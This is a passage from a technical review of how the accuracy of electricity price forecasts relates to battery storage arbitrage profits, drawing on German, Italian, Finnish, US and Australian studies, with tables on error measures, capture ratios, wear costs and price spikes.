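Each version produces seven forecasts, each using a different length of training history from 56 days to four years, and an eighth that averages those seven. Three model types with eight versions each and eight forecasts per version give 192 forecasts.

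The batteries are the one-hour and three-hour models described earlier. Each completes exactly one cycle every day, charging in one block of consecutive hours and discharging in a later block. The table shows the average daily profit in euros per MWh traded.

| Battery | Year | Perfect foresight | Best forecast | Mean of all forecasts | Worst forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour | 2020 | 6.23 | 4.32 | 3.38 | 0.45 |
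| One-hour | 2021 | 47.43 | 43.57 | 40.62 | 33.63 |
| One-hour | 2022 | 143.18 | 134.05 | 129.45 | 115.52 |
| One-hour | 2023 | 65.44 | 60.22 | 58.31 | 52.32 |
| One-hour | 2024 | 109.05 | 102.57 | 94.37 | 83.38 |
| Three-hour | 2020 | 1.70 | 0.67 | 0.24 | −1.73 |
| Three-hour | 2021 | 38.38 | 35.97 | 34.40 | 31.59 |
| Three-hour | 2022 | 122.98 | 117.25 | 114.91 | 107.89 |
| Three-hour | 2023 | 52.91 | 50.29 | 48.81 | 45.25 |
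| Three-hour | 2024 | 86.33 | 81.00 | 77.56 | 71.74 |

From 2021 to 2024, the one-hour battery earned between 15% and 30% more with the best forecast than with the worst. Profits from most forecasts were much closer together. In 2023 the standard deviation of profit across the pool was 1.80 euros, about 3% of the mean.

Even small percentage gains are worth having for a large battery. In 2024, dispatching with the best forecast earned 8.20 euros a day more per MWh of capacity than dispatching with the average one, or about 300,000 euros a year for a one-hour battery of 100 MWh. But the best forecast is known only in hindsight, so this is the most an operator could have gained by choosing from the pool, and a realistic gain would be smaller.

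### Which measures went with profit

For every 365-day window in the test period, Maciejowska and colleagues ranked the forecasts by each measure and by average profit, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They then averaged the correlations across windows. Corr-f also uses Spearman's formula, but it compares hours within a day rather than forecasts within the pool. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation. Forecasts that earned more profit tended to have a higher Corr-f and lower values of the other measures.

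| Measure | One-hour battery, all forecasts | ARX only | NARX only | LEAR only | Three-hour battery, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Cov-e | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Corr-f | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MHD | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| MPD | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

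MAE and RMSE were nearly useless for choosing a forecast for the one-hour battery, and entirely useless for choosing among the LEAR models. The NARX models had the smallest errors but yielded no more profit than the others, and sometimes less. The LEAR models had the best Corr-f and generally the highest profits.

In a 2025 talk about the study, Maciejowska and colleagues reported that pooling the coefficients also brought the highest profits for all three model types, although pooled ARX and LEAR models had larger errors than models with separate coefficients for each hour. The paper itself, however, describes the pooled forecasts as accurate too. Pooling probably raises profits because 24 separate regressions each make their own estimation mistakes, which can put neighbouring hours in the wrong order. A pooled model's mistakes are more similar from hour to hour, so they disturb the order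 less.

The correlation between MAE and profit weakened from about −0.45 in windows that include 2020 to about −0.06 in 2021. In the last two years it moved between −0.24 and 0.12, so at times the less accurate forecasts were slightly more profitable. MHD did well until the final year, when its correlation for the one-hour battery fell from 0.75 to 0.1. The paper attributes this to solar power, which has added a second price low at midday to the one at night. A forecast that picks the wrong low may be off by ten hours but lose almost no profit.

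Corr-f also weakened. It stayed near its average until the second half of 2023, but by the end of 2024 it had dropped to 0.26 for the one-hour battery. For the three-hour battery, it never fell below 0.62. MPD stayed above 0.90 for the one-hour battery and above 0.76 for the three-hour battery throughout.

### How much of the result is built in

MPD does so well largely because it is almost the same thing as lost profit. Suppose the cheapest hour of the day comes before the dearest, both in the actual prices and in the forecast. The one-hour battery then buys and sells in exactly the hours that MPD looks at. Wear costs are the same for any pair of hours, so they cancel, and

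regret = 0.97 × (P_max − selling price) + (buying price − P_min) ÷ 0.98

MPD is the same sum without the two efficiency factors. Perfect-foresight profit is the same for all 192 forecasts, so ranking them by MPD is nearly the same as ranking them by profit. The correlation of 0.96 therefore mostly follows from how MPD is defined.

MPD and the operator's loss can differ when the most expensive hour comes before the cheapest. In the earlier example with actual prices of 10, 30, 5 and 20, the forecast correctly identifies the cheapest and most expensive hours, so MPD is zero, but the operator who follows it still loses 5 euros.

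The three-hour battery trades in six hours of the day, but MPD covers only two. For this battery, MPD's correlation with profit is 0.90, barely higher than Corr-f's 0.89, and among the NARX forecasts Corr-f has a slightly higher correlation than MPD. An operator who has past forecasts and prices can simulate the battery with the right duration and costs and calculate the profit. MPD is more useful to someone who wants to compare forecasts without a particular battery in mind, such as a forecast provider.

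The result for Corr-f is more informative, because Corr-f covers all 24 hours and isn't a profit calculation in another form. But because it covers every hour, it can be a poor guide to a forecast's value for a battery that trades in only a few. If a forecast is exact except that it swaps the prices of the cheapest and most expensive hours, its Spearman correlation is still 0.54, although a one-hour battery that follows it will trade in the wrong hours. A forecast that gets those two hours right but reverses the order of the other 22 has a correlation of −0.54, yet a one-hour battery that follows it loses no profit if the cheapest hour comes before the most expensive one.

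In *Price Information Is Not Enough*, Le Roux-Tardif (2026) used 939 days of French day-ahead prices to test the swap, exchanging only the lowest and highest prices in an otherwise exact forecast. This cut revenue by 53% for a two-hour battery limited to one and a half cycles a day. A longer-duration battery uses more of the day's hours, so its profit depends more on the whole price ranking. This is consistent with the steadier correlation between Corr-f and profit for the three-hour battery.

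The trading rule in the German study also puts MAE at a disadvantage. Since the battery must complete one cycle a day, a level error can't affect its schedule, but MAE and RMSE still count it. The other measures can fail too when the battery may stay idle. Mukherjee and Panda give an example with a lossless battery, a total trading cost of 4 and actual prices of 5 and 10. A forecast of 7 and 14 leads the operator to trade and earn 1. Cutting the forecast to a price cap of 10 gives 7 and 10, which lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 2, but the expected spread no longer covers the cost, so the operator stays idle and earns nothing. Yet both forecasts score perfectly on Spearman correlation, MHD and MPD.

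### Similar and dissimilar forecasts

The correlation between MAE and profit depends on how much MAE differs across the pool of forecasts, as well as on how much profit an error loses. Suppose each extra euro of MAE lowers profit by 1 euro, and features of the forecasts unrelated to MAE make profit vary with a standard deviation of 2 euros. If MAE has a standard deviation of 0.5 euros across the pool, its correlation with profit is about −0.24. If the standard deviation of MAE is 5 euros, the correlation is about −0.93, even though each extra euro of MAE still lowers profit by 1 euro.

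The 192 forecasts share most of their inputs, and all come from models that researchers already consider good. This narrow spread in quality, which statisticians call restriction of range, probably explains part of the weak result for MAE. It can't easily explain all of it, because Corr-f did much better on the same forecasts. Still, a correlation of 0.17 among competent forecasts is weak evidence of what happens when an operator compares a good forecast with a bad one.

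Commercial forecasts can differ more. In *Evaluation of Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasts for Multi-Market Optimization*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, Heikkilä (2026) compared anonymous forecasts of Finnish day-ahead prices from five providers. The hourly data run from October 2024 to September 2025, and the quarter-hourly data from October 2025 to the start of February 2026. Forecast 5 covers only the second period.

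| Period | Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Corr-f | MPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 4 | 15.13 | 28.82 | 0.82 | 14.18 |
| Hourly | 3 | 15.84 | 27.62 | 0.75 | 17.63 |
| Hourly | 1 | 17.03 | 29.89 | 0.80 | 17.62 |
| Hourly | 2 | 22.76 | 38.92 | 0.55 | 37.41 |
| Quarter-hourly | 4 | 14.64 | 24.10 | 0.82 | 22.45 |
| Quarter-hourly | 3 | 17.02 | 25.89 | 0.79 | 24.68 |
| Quarter-hourly | 1 | 18.72 | 29.50 | 0.80 | 27.04 |
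| Quarter-hourly | 2 | 19.93 | 30.99 | 0.71 | 33.64 |
| Quarter-hourly | 5 | 24.00 | 34.33 | 0.66 | 38.94 |

In the quarter-hourly period, MAE, RMSE and MPD rank the five forecasts in the same order. In the hourly period, Forecast 2 is clearly the worst on every measure shown, and the measures differ only in how they rank the other three. Heikkilä concludes that error measures alone are not enough to choose a forecast, but in these tables the best forecast by MAE is also the best by MPD. The thesis did not simulate trading, so MPD is used here as a substitute for profit. It is a poorer substitute in the quarter-hourly data because few batteries can charge fully in 15 minutes.

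Heikkilä also separated the quarter of days with the widest price ranges from the rest. On those volatile days in the hourly period, Forecast 4 ordered the hours slightly better than on normal days, with a Corr-f of 0.86 against 0.81, but its MPD was 33.46 euros against 7.66. More than half of its total MPD therefore came from a quarter of the days. Corr-f weights every day equally, however much money is at stake, which may be one reason it no longer tracked the one-hour battery's profit in Germany in 2024.

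Experiments with artificial errors cover a much wider range of accuracy. Le Roux-Tardif added random noise to the actual French prices, with standard deviations from 1 to 1,280 euros. Across these signals, and several ways of using them, average daily rank agreement explained 99% of the variation in revenue. This link is stronger than the one for Corr-f in the German pool, as would be expected when signals range from nearly perfect to nearly worthless. When the operator treated the noisy signal as the forecast, accuracy and revenue both kept falling as the noise grew.

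*Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulation of German trading in May 2024. Using a commercial day-ahead forecast with an MAE of 10.65 euros did not reduce total revenue, because later trading made up for the lower day-ahead income. In continuous trading, artificially increasing volatility by 10% cost only about 800 euros, but a 50% increase cut revenue from that market by 20%, and a 100% increase cut it by about 69%.

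Among serious models, the most accurate can also be the most profitable. In the comparison by Lipiecki and Weron, a family of general-purpose models called TabPFN was significantly more accurate than the specialised models in Germany, Poland and Spain. It also earned the most when the battery's orders had no price limits, the trading rule closest to the one in the 192-forecast study. A specialised neural network earned more only under more cautious trading rules.

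The most direct challenge comes from *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026). In simulated continuous trading in Germany in 2023 and 2024, larger forecast errors went with lower daily profits, which the paper contrasts with the weak correlations in the day-ahead studies. The experiments ranged from naive benchmarks to perfect foresight, so restriction of range was less of a problem. The forecast also set the prices at which the battery offered to buy and sell, so a level error could leave an order unfilled or make the battery sell too cheaply. The same error would have had little effect in a day-ahead auction where the operator accepts any price.

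### Choosing a forecast from past results

The German correlations are between each measure and profit over the same 365 days. An operator has to choose a forecast before the profits are known, so a measure is useful only if forecasts that score well on it one year tend to lead to high profits the next.

*Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, by Serafin and Nitka, compares seven methods in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024, and its yearly results allow a rough check. Within each market, all seven methods use the same regression and differ only in which past data they use and whether they average several forecasts. The simplest uses the last 728 days. Two others average forecasts based on shorter and longer periods. The remaining four favour past observations that resemble the day ahead, for instance in expected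 demand and fuel prices. The most elaborate of these, ARHNN, also averages forecasts based on samples of different sizes. The table adds up the yearly profits.

| Method | Germany (euros) | Spain (euros) | New England (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 728 days | 55,331 | 9,573 | 2,424 |
| Average over 6 periods | 58,058 | 11,165 | 2,724 |
| Average over 673 periods | 57,284 | 11,707 | 2,636 |
| ARHNN | 57,918 | 11,250 | 2,938 |
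| 182 most similar observations | 58,282 | 9,584 | 2,574 |
| 364 most similar observations | 58,167 | 10,909 | 2,864 |
| All observations, weighted by similarity | 57,333 | 11,629 | 2,788 |

ARHNN had the lowest RMSE in eleven of the twelve combinations of market and year, but it was never the most profitable method. No other method was consistently the most profitable either, and in Germany a different one earned the most in each of the four years. ARHNN was never the least profitable, though, and it earned the most in New England over the four years combined. The method that learns from the last 728 days had the highest RMSE in eleven of the twelve cases and earned the least over the four years in all three markets. In Germany it earned about 5% less than the best method, while the other six were within 2% of one another.

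An operator who chose each year's most profitable method for the following year would have done little better than chance. Across the nine choices (three markets and three changes of year), the chosen method would have ranked 3.7th out of seven on average, compared with 4th for a random choice. In New England, the most profitable method in 2021 was the least profitable in 2022. Choosing the method with the lowest RMSE in the previous year instead would have given an average rank of 2.8.

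Nine choices are too few to be conclusive, especially as eight of the nine choices by RMSE were ARHNN. But the difference has a plausible explanation. A year's profit depends heavily on a few dozen trades, so luck affects it a lot, while RMSE is calculated from all 8,760 hours. A measure only loosely related to profit may therefore predict next year's profit better than last year's profit does.

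## How much profit simple and inaccurate forecasts already capture

Much of a battery's profit comes from price patterns that repeat daily. An operator can exploit these patterns without a forecasting model, so the profit from doing so is a baseline for judging how much a good forecast adds.

### A schedule copied from two weeks earlier

The best-known baseline comes from Sioshansi, Denholm and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Value of Electricity Storage in PJM*. They simulated 12-hour storage with a round-trip efficiency of 80%, using PJM market prices from 2002 to 2007. They computed the best schedule for each two-week period with perfect foresight, then repeated it hour for hour over the next two weeks, at the new prices. The repeated schedule earned about 85% or more of the perfect-foresight profit in each of the six years.

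Copying the schedule amounts to forecasting that every price will equal the price in the same hour 14 days earlier. This works because prices were lower at night than by day and lower at weekends than during the week. A two-week lag matches each day with the same day of the week and is short enough that the seasons hardly change the daily pattern. The method can't anticipate a heatwave or a power plant failure, so Sioshansi and colleagues regard its profit as a lower bound that even basic forecasting would exceed.

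Their result is a common justification for valuing storage as if the operator knew all prices in advance. Mercier, Olivier and De Jaeger (2023), in *The Value of Electricity Storage Arbitrage on Day-Ahead Markets across Europe*, cite it for that purpose and do not test any forecasts. But they also cite Antweiler (2021), who found that relying on a forecast cut the value of arbitrage in Ontario's real-time market by about half, and at some locations by much more. From 2014 to 2017, Ontario's price was negative more than 20% of the time, and its standard deviation was about 150% of its average.

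Mercier and colleagues point out that real-time prices depend on events nobody can know a day ahead, while day-ahead prices come from an auction based on what traders know just before it closes. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because their literature survey lists the PJM study as using real-time prices too. The PJM prices were demand-weighted averages over the whole region, which probably smoothed out many local spikes. The regularity of the prices seems to matter at least as much as the type of market.

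Operators can also rely less on their forecasts by using exclusive blocks in day-ahead auctions. They submit several alternative orders and the exchange executes at most one, so that the trade takes place at the most profitable time. Simulations that make operators choose the hours in advance leave this out, and may understate how much operators can earn with a crude forecast.

### A moving average against more elaborate models

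*A Comparative Analysis of Price Forecasting Methods for Maximizing Battery Storage Profits* (2025) tested several forecasts on day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024 in Sardinia, one of Italy's price zones. The simulation used a four-hour battery (1 MW, 4 MWh) with no energy losses or trading fees and negligible running costs.

| Forecast | How it works | Average capture ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) | Separates past prices into trends, cycles and noise, then extends the trends and cycles | 98% |
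| 30-day moving average | Averages the price in the same hour over the last 30 days | 90.5% |
| ARIMA and SARIMA, same structure for all hours | Linear models of past prices and past errors; SARIMA adds a weekly cycle | about 89–90% |
| Random forest, one for the whole day | Averages 500 decision trees based on the previous price and the calendar | 86.9% |
| Random forest, one for each hour | The same method with 24 separate models | 74.7% |

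The moving average needs no fitting, yet it earned about as much as the ARIMA models, which had much lower RMSEs. The 24 separate random forests had an RMSE more than 40% lower than the single forest but captured 12 percentage points less of the available profit. The paper attributes this to errors that were unrelated from hour to hour and so disturbed the forecast order of prices. Separate hourly regressions seem to have a similar effect in Germany.

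The results for 26 February 2022 show why a crude forecast can do so well. With perfect foresight, the battery would have earned 428.32 euros. The schedule based on the moving average matched the best schedule in only 15 of the 24 hours, yet it earned 385.75 euros, or 90%. Where it differed, it usually acted an hour too early or too late, which lost little profit because prices in neighbouring hours tend to be similar.

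The 98% for SSA needs confirmation from another test. The model uses only past prices and no forecast of the next day's wind, so some regret should be unavoidable. Its two settings were also chosen from 504 combinations to minimize forecast error. If that search included the test years, the settings were partly fitted to the prices used to test them. The results for the simpler methods don't depend on such a search and agree better with the other evidence.

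### What pretrained models add

Pretrained models learn from large collections of data and can then forecast electricity prices without further training. Lipiecki and Weron tested how much profit depends on accuracy among these models and specialised ones. Their battery holds 1 MWh, charges or discharges in one hour and is 95% efficient in each direction, and each cycle costs 25 euros. The table shows results for 2021 to 2025 when the operator sets no price limits. DDNN-JSU is a neural network designed for electricity prices, and the other models are pretrained. Moirai-2 had the highest MAE in all three markets.

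| Market | Model | MAE (euros) | Five-year profit (euros) | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 132,716 | 92.5% |
| Germany | DDNN-JSU | 14.58 | 130,434 | 90.9% |
| Germany | Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 121,823 | 84.9% |
| Poland | TabPFN-3 | 13.25 | 106,685 | 86.4% |
| Poland | DDNN-JSU | 14.97 | 104,132 | 84.4% |
| Poland | Moirai-2 | 18.21 | 100,886 | 81.7% |
| Spain | TabPFN-TS-3 | 11.47 | 64,595 | 83.3% |
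| Spain | DDNN-JSU | 12.66 | 63,183 | 81.5% |
| Spain | Moirai-2 | 15.33 | 60,600 | 78.1% |

In Germany, TabPFN-TS-3 had a 41% lower MAE than Moirai-2 but earned only 9% more profit. More accurate models generally earned more, but the extra profit was small compared with what even the least accurate model earned. The accuracy and profit rankings also did not match exactly. In Germany and Spain, the most profitable model had the third-lowest MAE. TimesFM-2.5, another pretrained model, was more accurate than Moirai-2 in Poland and Spain but earned slightly less in both.

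Spain had the lowest capture ratios even though its forecasts had the lowest errors. One likely reason is that the battery had less to earn there. With perfect foresight, it would have made about 42 euros a day in Spain and 79 in Germany, after the same cost of 25 euros per cycle.

### Why wear costs lower the capture ratio

Suppose a lossless battery completes one cycle a day. Let G be the best spread available, C the wear cost of the cycle, and r the amount by which the forecast-based spread falls short of the best one. Then

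capture ratio = 1 − r / (G − C)

Wear costs lower the capture ratio even when the forecast is equally good. If the best spread is 60 euros and the operator obtains 51, the shortfall is 9 euros and the ratio without wear costs is 85%. With a wear cost of 40 euros, the operator earns 11 euros out of a possible 20, and the ratio is 55%. With a wear cost of 50 euros, the operator earns 1 euro out of a possible 10, and the ratio is 10%.

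The wear cost explains most of the variation in capture ratio between years in the German test of 192 forecasts by Maciejowska and colleagues. The average ratio for the one-hour battery was 54% in 2020 and 90% in 2022. Adding the wear cost of 23.26 euros back to both the actual and the perfect-foresight profit gives a ratio of between 89% and 92% in every year from 2020 to 2024. The forecasts therefore captured about the same share of the available spreads each year, but in 2020 the wear cost offset most of the resulting revenue.

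Wear costs had an even larger effect in *The impact of electricity price forecasting on the optimal day-ahead dispatch* (Tadayon, Detering and colleagues, 2025). Their models forecast day-ahead prices from the prices of the past few days, and an optimisation program then chose the battery's schedule. Without wear costs, the operator missed 28.27% of the maximum revenue, a capture ratio of about 72%. When the program included wear costs, the operator missed 84.84%, a capture ratio of about 15%.

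The arithmetic above can explain a fall of this size, but skipped trades may also have contributed. A forecast built from several past days tends to be flatter than any of them, and the narrower predicted spreads lead an operator with wear costs to skip profitable trades.

A high capture ratio for a battery without costs, such as the one in Sardinia, therefore doesn't imply a high ratio for a battery with high costs. A low ratio also doesn't mean that a better forecast would add much profit.

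### Duration and how far ahead the operator plans

In a day-ahead auction, forecast errors matter less for longer-duration batteries, which trade in more hours, so one badly chosen hour affects a smaller part of the trade. In the German test, the three-hour battery captured between 92% and 95% of the available spread before wear costs, a few percentage points more than the one-hour battery. In Sardinia, doubling the battery's power cut its duration from four hours to two and lowered the single random forest's capture ratio from 86.9% to 81.6%. The ratio for SSA fell by only about one percentage point.

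After wear costs, the longer-duration battery can still capture a smaller share of its perfect-foresight profit because its average spread is narrower. In 2020, when German spreads were thin, the three-hour battery captured 14% on average, compared with 54% for the one-hour battery.

The advantage of a long duration also disappears if the storage takes so long to fill that its operator has to plan several days ahead. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026), de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues simulated operators who revise their plans as new forecasts arrive. A fast battery finishes its cycle before the later, less reliable part of the forecast matters. Slower storage, such as flow batteries and hydrogen, depends more on prices further ahead, which are harder to forecast. The less reliable the forecasts were, the shorter the best planning horizon was.

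Ordinary batteries lose little revenue when their operators ignore later days. Mercier and colleagues cite a study of pumped storage by Connolly and colleagues (2011), in which planning one day at a time captured 97% of the revenue from planning a whole year at once, with prices known in advance in both cases. Storage also gets most of its value from trades within a day. In the PJM study, four hours of storage captured more than half of the value of unlimited storage, and eight hours captured about 85%.

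When prices are irregular, the share of profit that a simple forecast captures depends more on the market than on battery duration or wear costs. Using the previous day's prices as the forecast captured about 94% of perfect-foresight profit in an Indian day-ahead test, but only 33% in a German intraday test.

### Batteries on a customer's premises

A battery at a factory, hospital or home usually saves money on the customer's electricity bill instead of trading in a wholesale market. The customer knows the tariff in advance, so there is no price to forecast. If the tariff depends only on the time of day, and the customer always uses more electricity than the battery can deliver, a fixed schedule is optimal.

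Solar panels and demand charges make forecasts necessary again. A demand charge is based on the highest power the customer draws from the grid in a billing period, so the operator has to know when that peak will come. Mirletz and Laws (2023) simulated a solar-battery system at a hospital in Puerto Rico, with 3.66 MW of panels and a 550 kW, 6,500 kWh battery. They used actual day-ahead weather forecasts for 2018 to predict the solar output and the hospital's demand. The RMSE was 493 kW for solar output and 33 kW for demand.

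The table shows the value of the whole system over 25 years, in millions of dollars, with future savings discounted.

| Dispatch method | Perfect forecast | Day-ahead forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak shaving: keep grid power below a target | 8.12 | 8.05 | 0.9% |
| Price signals: peak shaving that also considers the tariff | 8.84 | 8.73 | 1.2% |
| Optimised plan for 24 hours, revised every hour | 8.43 | 7.74 | 8.2% |
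| Optimised plan for the full year, never revised | 8.52 | 7.61 | 10.7% |
| Fixed schedule without a forecast | 7.64 | 7.64 | none |

Mirletz and Laws conclude that assuming a perfect forecast overstates the value of a solar and battery system by 1% to 8%, excluding the fixed plan, which is never revised. The two simplest methods lost the least because they use the forecast mainly to set a target for grid power, and the battery then responds to actual demand and solar output. Most of the losses came from demand charges, which rose by 9.4% with the two simple methods, 52% with the revised plan and 118% with the fixed plan.

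On 23 June, for example, the hospital's grid demand peaked at 11 am. The forecast had put the day's highest solar output at that hour, so the methods that relied on it scheduled the battery to charge then. The methods with access to current data stopped charging when solar output was lower than forecast. The full-year plan kept the battery charging, which made the peak higher.

The losses look small partly because they are percentages of the combined value of the solar panels and the battery. Compared with the fixed schedule, the price-signals method added $1.20 million to the system's value with a perfect forecast and $1.09 million with the real forecast. Forecast errors therefore cost about 9% of the value the method could add.

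### What a percentage point is worth

To compare a better forecast with its price, an operator needs to convert the capture ratio into money:

extra income per MW-year = gain in capture ratio × perfect-foresight profit per MW-year

Both figures must refer to the same battery, market and costs. Lipiecki and Weron's battery charges fully in one hour, so its power is about 1 MW. Dividing its five-year perfect-foresight profit by five gives the yearly values below.

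| Market | Perfect-foresight profit (euros per MW-year) | Value of one percentage point (euros per MW-year) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 28,695 | 287 |
| Poland | 24,688 | 247 |
| Spain | 15,512 | 155 |

Switching from LEAR, the specialised regression in the same test, to TabPFN-TS-3 would have raised a German operator's capture ratio from 89.8% to 92.5%, worth about 775 euros per MW-year. That is about 7,750 euros a year for a 10 MW battery and 77,500 for a 100 MW battery. If the better forecast cost 30,000 euros a year more, it would pay for itself only for batteries larger than about 39 MW. In Spain, the same switch would have brought 387 euros per MW-year, so the battery would have to be larger than about 78 MW. These gains are known only in hindsight, so a cautious operator would assume smaller ones.

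The same calculation gives an upper limit on what any forecast could add to the copied schedule's profit. In PJM, the 12-hour device would have earned about $60,000 to $110,000 per MW-year with perfect foresight. The copied schedule missed at most about 15% of this, or roughly $9,000 to $16,500, some of which no forecast could have recovered.

The value of a percentage point can also vary greatly from year to year. For the one-hour battery in the German test of 192 forecasts, it was about 23 euros per MW-year in 2020 and 523 in 2022. An operator signing a multi-year contract should therefore repeat the calculation with both narrow and wide spreads.

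All the European price tests in this section use hourly prices, so their money values are probably too low now that the market has moved to quarter-hourly prices, as it did in October 2025. Rystad Energy's *Economic outlook for Europe’s battery storage improving under new pricing structure* estimates that the change has raised arbitrage potential by 14% on average across European markets. A 14% increase would raise the value of a percentage point in Germany from 287 to about 327 euros per MW-year. Capture ratios may be lower than in the hourly tests, because an operator now also has to forecast how prices vary within each hour.

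## When errors are expensive: price spikes, thin spreads and trading too often

Simple forecasts capture most of the available profit where prices follow much the same pattern every day. They do far worse where a few short price spikes provide most of the profit, as in Australia's National Electricity Market. Forecast errors also take a large share of profit when the spread barely covers energy losses and wear. In both situations, an optimisation program can increase these losses because it tends to select trades whose forecasts are too optimistic.

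### Missed spikes and false spikes

Australian real-time prices are usually below a few hundred Australian dollars per MWh, but in 2025 they could jump to A$17,500 for a few minutes when supply was short. These jumps account for most of the average forecast error. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) reports that AEMO's half-hourly pre-dispatch forecast had a mean absolute error of A$223.82 in 2021 and a median absolute error of A$18.17. *Uncertainty Discounting in Deterministic Black Box Price Predictions for Energy Arbitrage* (2025) points out that the forecast also gives a single price for each period, with no range. An operator can't tell whether a spike is nearly certain or merely possible.

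Suppose an operator with a full battery can sell 1 MWh at 17:00 for A$150. The price at 18:00 has a 99% chance of being A$100 and a 1% chance of being A$10,000. Selling at 17:00 gives up A$9,850 if the price spikes, while waiting loses A$50 if it doesn't. Waiting therefore earns more on average if the chance of a spike is above about 0.5%. The expected price at 18:00 is A$199, so the operator should wait. A forecast of A$100 has about half the expected absolute error of a forecast of A$199, but it leads the operator to sell at 17:00 and earn A$49 less on average.

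A mistake also affects later periods. *Online Energy Storage Arbitrage under Imperfect Predictions* (2025) stresses that each trade changes the battery's charge and therefore which trades it can make next. A two-hour battery that has just sold everything needs roughly two hours to refill, and a spike lasting a few minutes will be over by then. Forecasting a spike that never comes can also lead the operator to charge at a high price or hold energy through the real peak.

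### Twelve days in South Australia

In the Griffith University working paper *Risk-aware battery arbitrage optimisation using Quantile-Based Price Forecast Error Adjustment*, Imannezhad, Soederberg and colleagues (2026) simulated a 25 MW, 50 MWh battery on twelve days of 2025, chosen to cover calm, moderately volatile and extreme conditions. The battery is 92% efficient in each direction, uses only the middle 80% of its capacity and may switch from charging to discharging once a day. The simulation assumes zero wear costs. The operator makes one plan from the pre-dispatch forecast published around midnight and never revises that plan.

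The table adds up the study's daily revenues, in Australian dollars.

| Day | What the forecast showed | Revenue with the forecast | Perfect foresight | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | No spike | 11,809 | 264,596 | 4% |
| 12 February | A spike at about the right time | 192,208 | 196,026 | 98% |
| 12 June | Spikes at about the right time, but too large | 341,984 | 445,242 | 77% |
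| 2 July | Spikes, but not the right pattern | 178,188 | 415,634 | 43% |
| Eight other days | Mostly small errors | 52,001 | 84,202 | 62% |
| All twelve days | | 776,190 | 1,405,699 | 55% |

The four spike days account for 94% of the perfect-foresight revenue. Prices peaked at almost the same level on 1 February (A$17,412) and 12 February (A$17,500), but the operator captured 4% of the available revenue on the first day and 98% on the second. The forecast for 1 February showed only a mild evening rise. Discharging at full power for five minutes at that day's peak price would have earned about A$36,000, three times what the operator earned all day.

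On 12 June the operator charged the battery when forecast prices were low, then emptied it in anticipation of extreme prices that only partly materialised. On 2 July, when prices spiked several times, the operator sold some energy during the earlier rises but kept enough to profit from part of the late spike.

Calm days can also have low capture ratios. On 2 June, the calmest of the twelve days, the operator earned A$1,636 out of a possible A$7,188 because it charged too early and sold before the best prices. But the regret was about A$5,600, compared with A$253,000 on 1 February.

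A third of the chosen days had extreme spikes, which are rare in an ordinary year, so the 55% total is not an annual estimate. The single midnight plan is also a deliberate worst case. Real operators can change their bids during the day as AEMO updates its forecast, and would probably have caught part of the 1 February spike.

Imannezhad and colleagues cite a finding that even modest forecast errors can reduce revenue by up to 50%. The figure comes from *An Open-Source Energy Arbitrage Model Involving Price Bands for Risk Hedging*, in which Weber and Lu (2023) modelled a lithium-ion battery and a pumped hydro plant in the Australian market. It is the largest loss they found, relative to perfect forecasts, for an operator who does not hedge against forecast error. They measured the loss in levelised revenue, which spreads revenue over the lifetime of the storage, rather than in one year's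 income.

Most of the errors in that study were modest, but perhaps not the ones that mattered. Weber and Lu report that 95% of prices were within A$35 per MWh of the forecast. The remaining 5% averages 72 minutes a day, enough time to include every price spike in the year. A battery can therefore lose half the revenue even when the forecast is close nearly all the time.

Imannezhad and colleagues also cite Prakash, Bruce and MacGill (2025), who found that short-term forecast errors cut annual arbitrage revenue in Australia by 20% to 64%, with the largest losses for short-duration batteries. The University of Queensland, which ran a Tesla battery under automatic control, named inaccurate pre-dispatch forecasts as a main obstacle to profitable arbitrage.

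### Thin spreads

Australian batteries have recently traded on much narrower spreads. *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* (Heynes, 2026) reports that AEMO put the average battery spread at A$51 per MWh in the second quarter of 2026. An 85% fall implies a spread of about A$340 a year earlier, which spike days such as 12 June 2025 probably raised. *Australia's Batteries Won the Peak. The Spread Is the Scoreboard* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) puts the next quarter's spread at A$59, down from A$123.

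Batteries are partly responsible for thinner spreads. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026) describes how home batteries charge during the day and supply households after sunset, which moves demand away from the evening peak. Leitch (2026), in *Batteries start to drive up midday prices*, reports that midday prices rose from around zero to A$25–30 within a month, while evening peaks fell. Price spikes still matter, though. Nexithon Technologies attributes 38% of the battery fleet's October revenue to five days.

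Narrow spreads leave less room for error. Suppose a battery with the efficiency of the Griffith model has a wear cost of A$40 per MWh bought. If it buys at A$0 per MWh and sells at A$123, it earns about A$64 per MWh bought after losses and wear. If it buys at A$27 and sells at A$86, the spread is roughly half as wide, but the profit falls by about 90%, to less than A$6. The operator would wrongly skip the first trade only if the forecast selling price were about A$76 too low, while an error of about A$7 would be enough to rule out the second.

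A mistake about a trade that is close to breaking even costs little money. Let M be the true profit of a trade, and suppose the error in its forecast profit is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The operator trades if the forecast profit is positive. The expected regret is then

|M| × Φ(−|M| / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the second factor is the probability of making the wrong choice. Expected regret is greatest when |M| is about three-quarters of σ, and even then it is only 0.17σ. With a typical error of A$20, the operator loses at most A$3.40 per MWh on average. That is small beside a missed spike, but large beside a profit of A$6.

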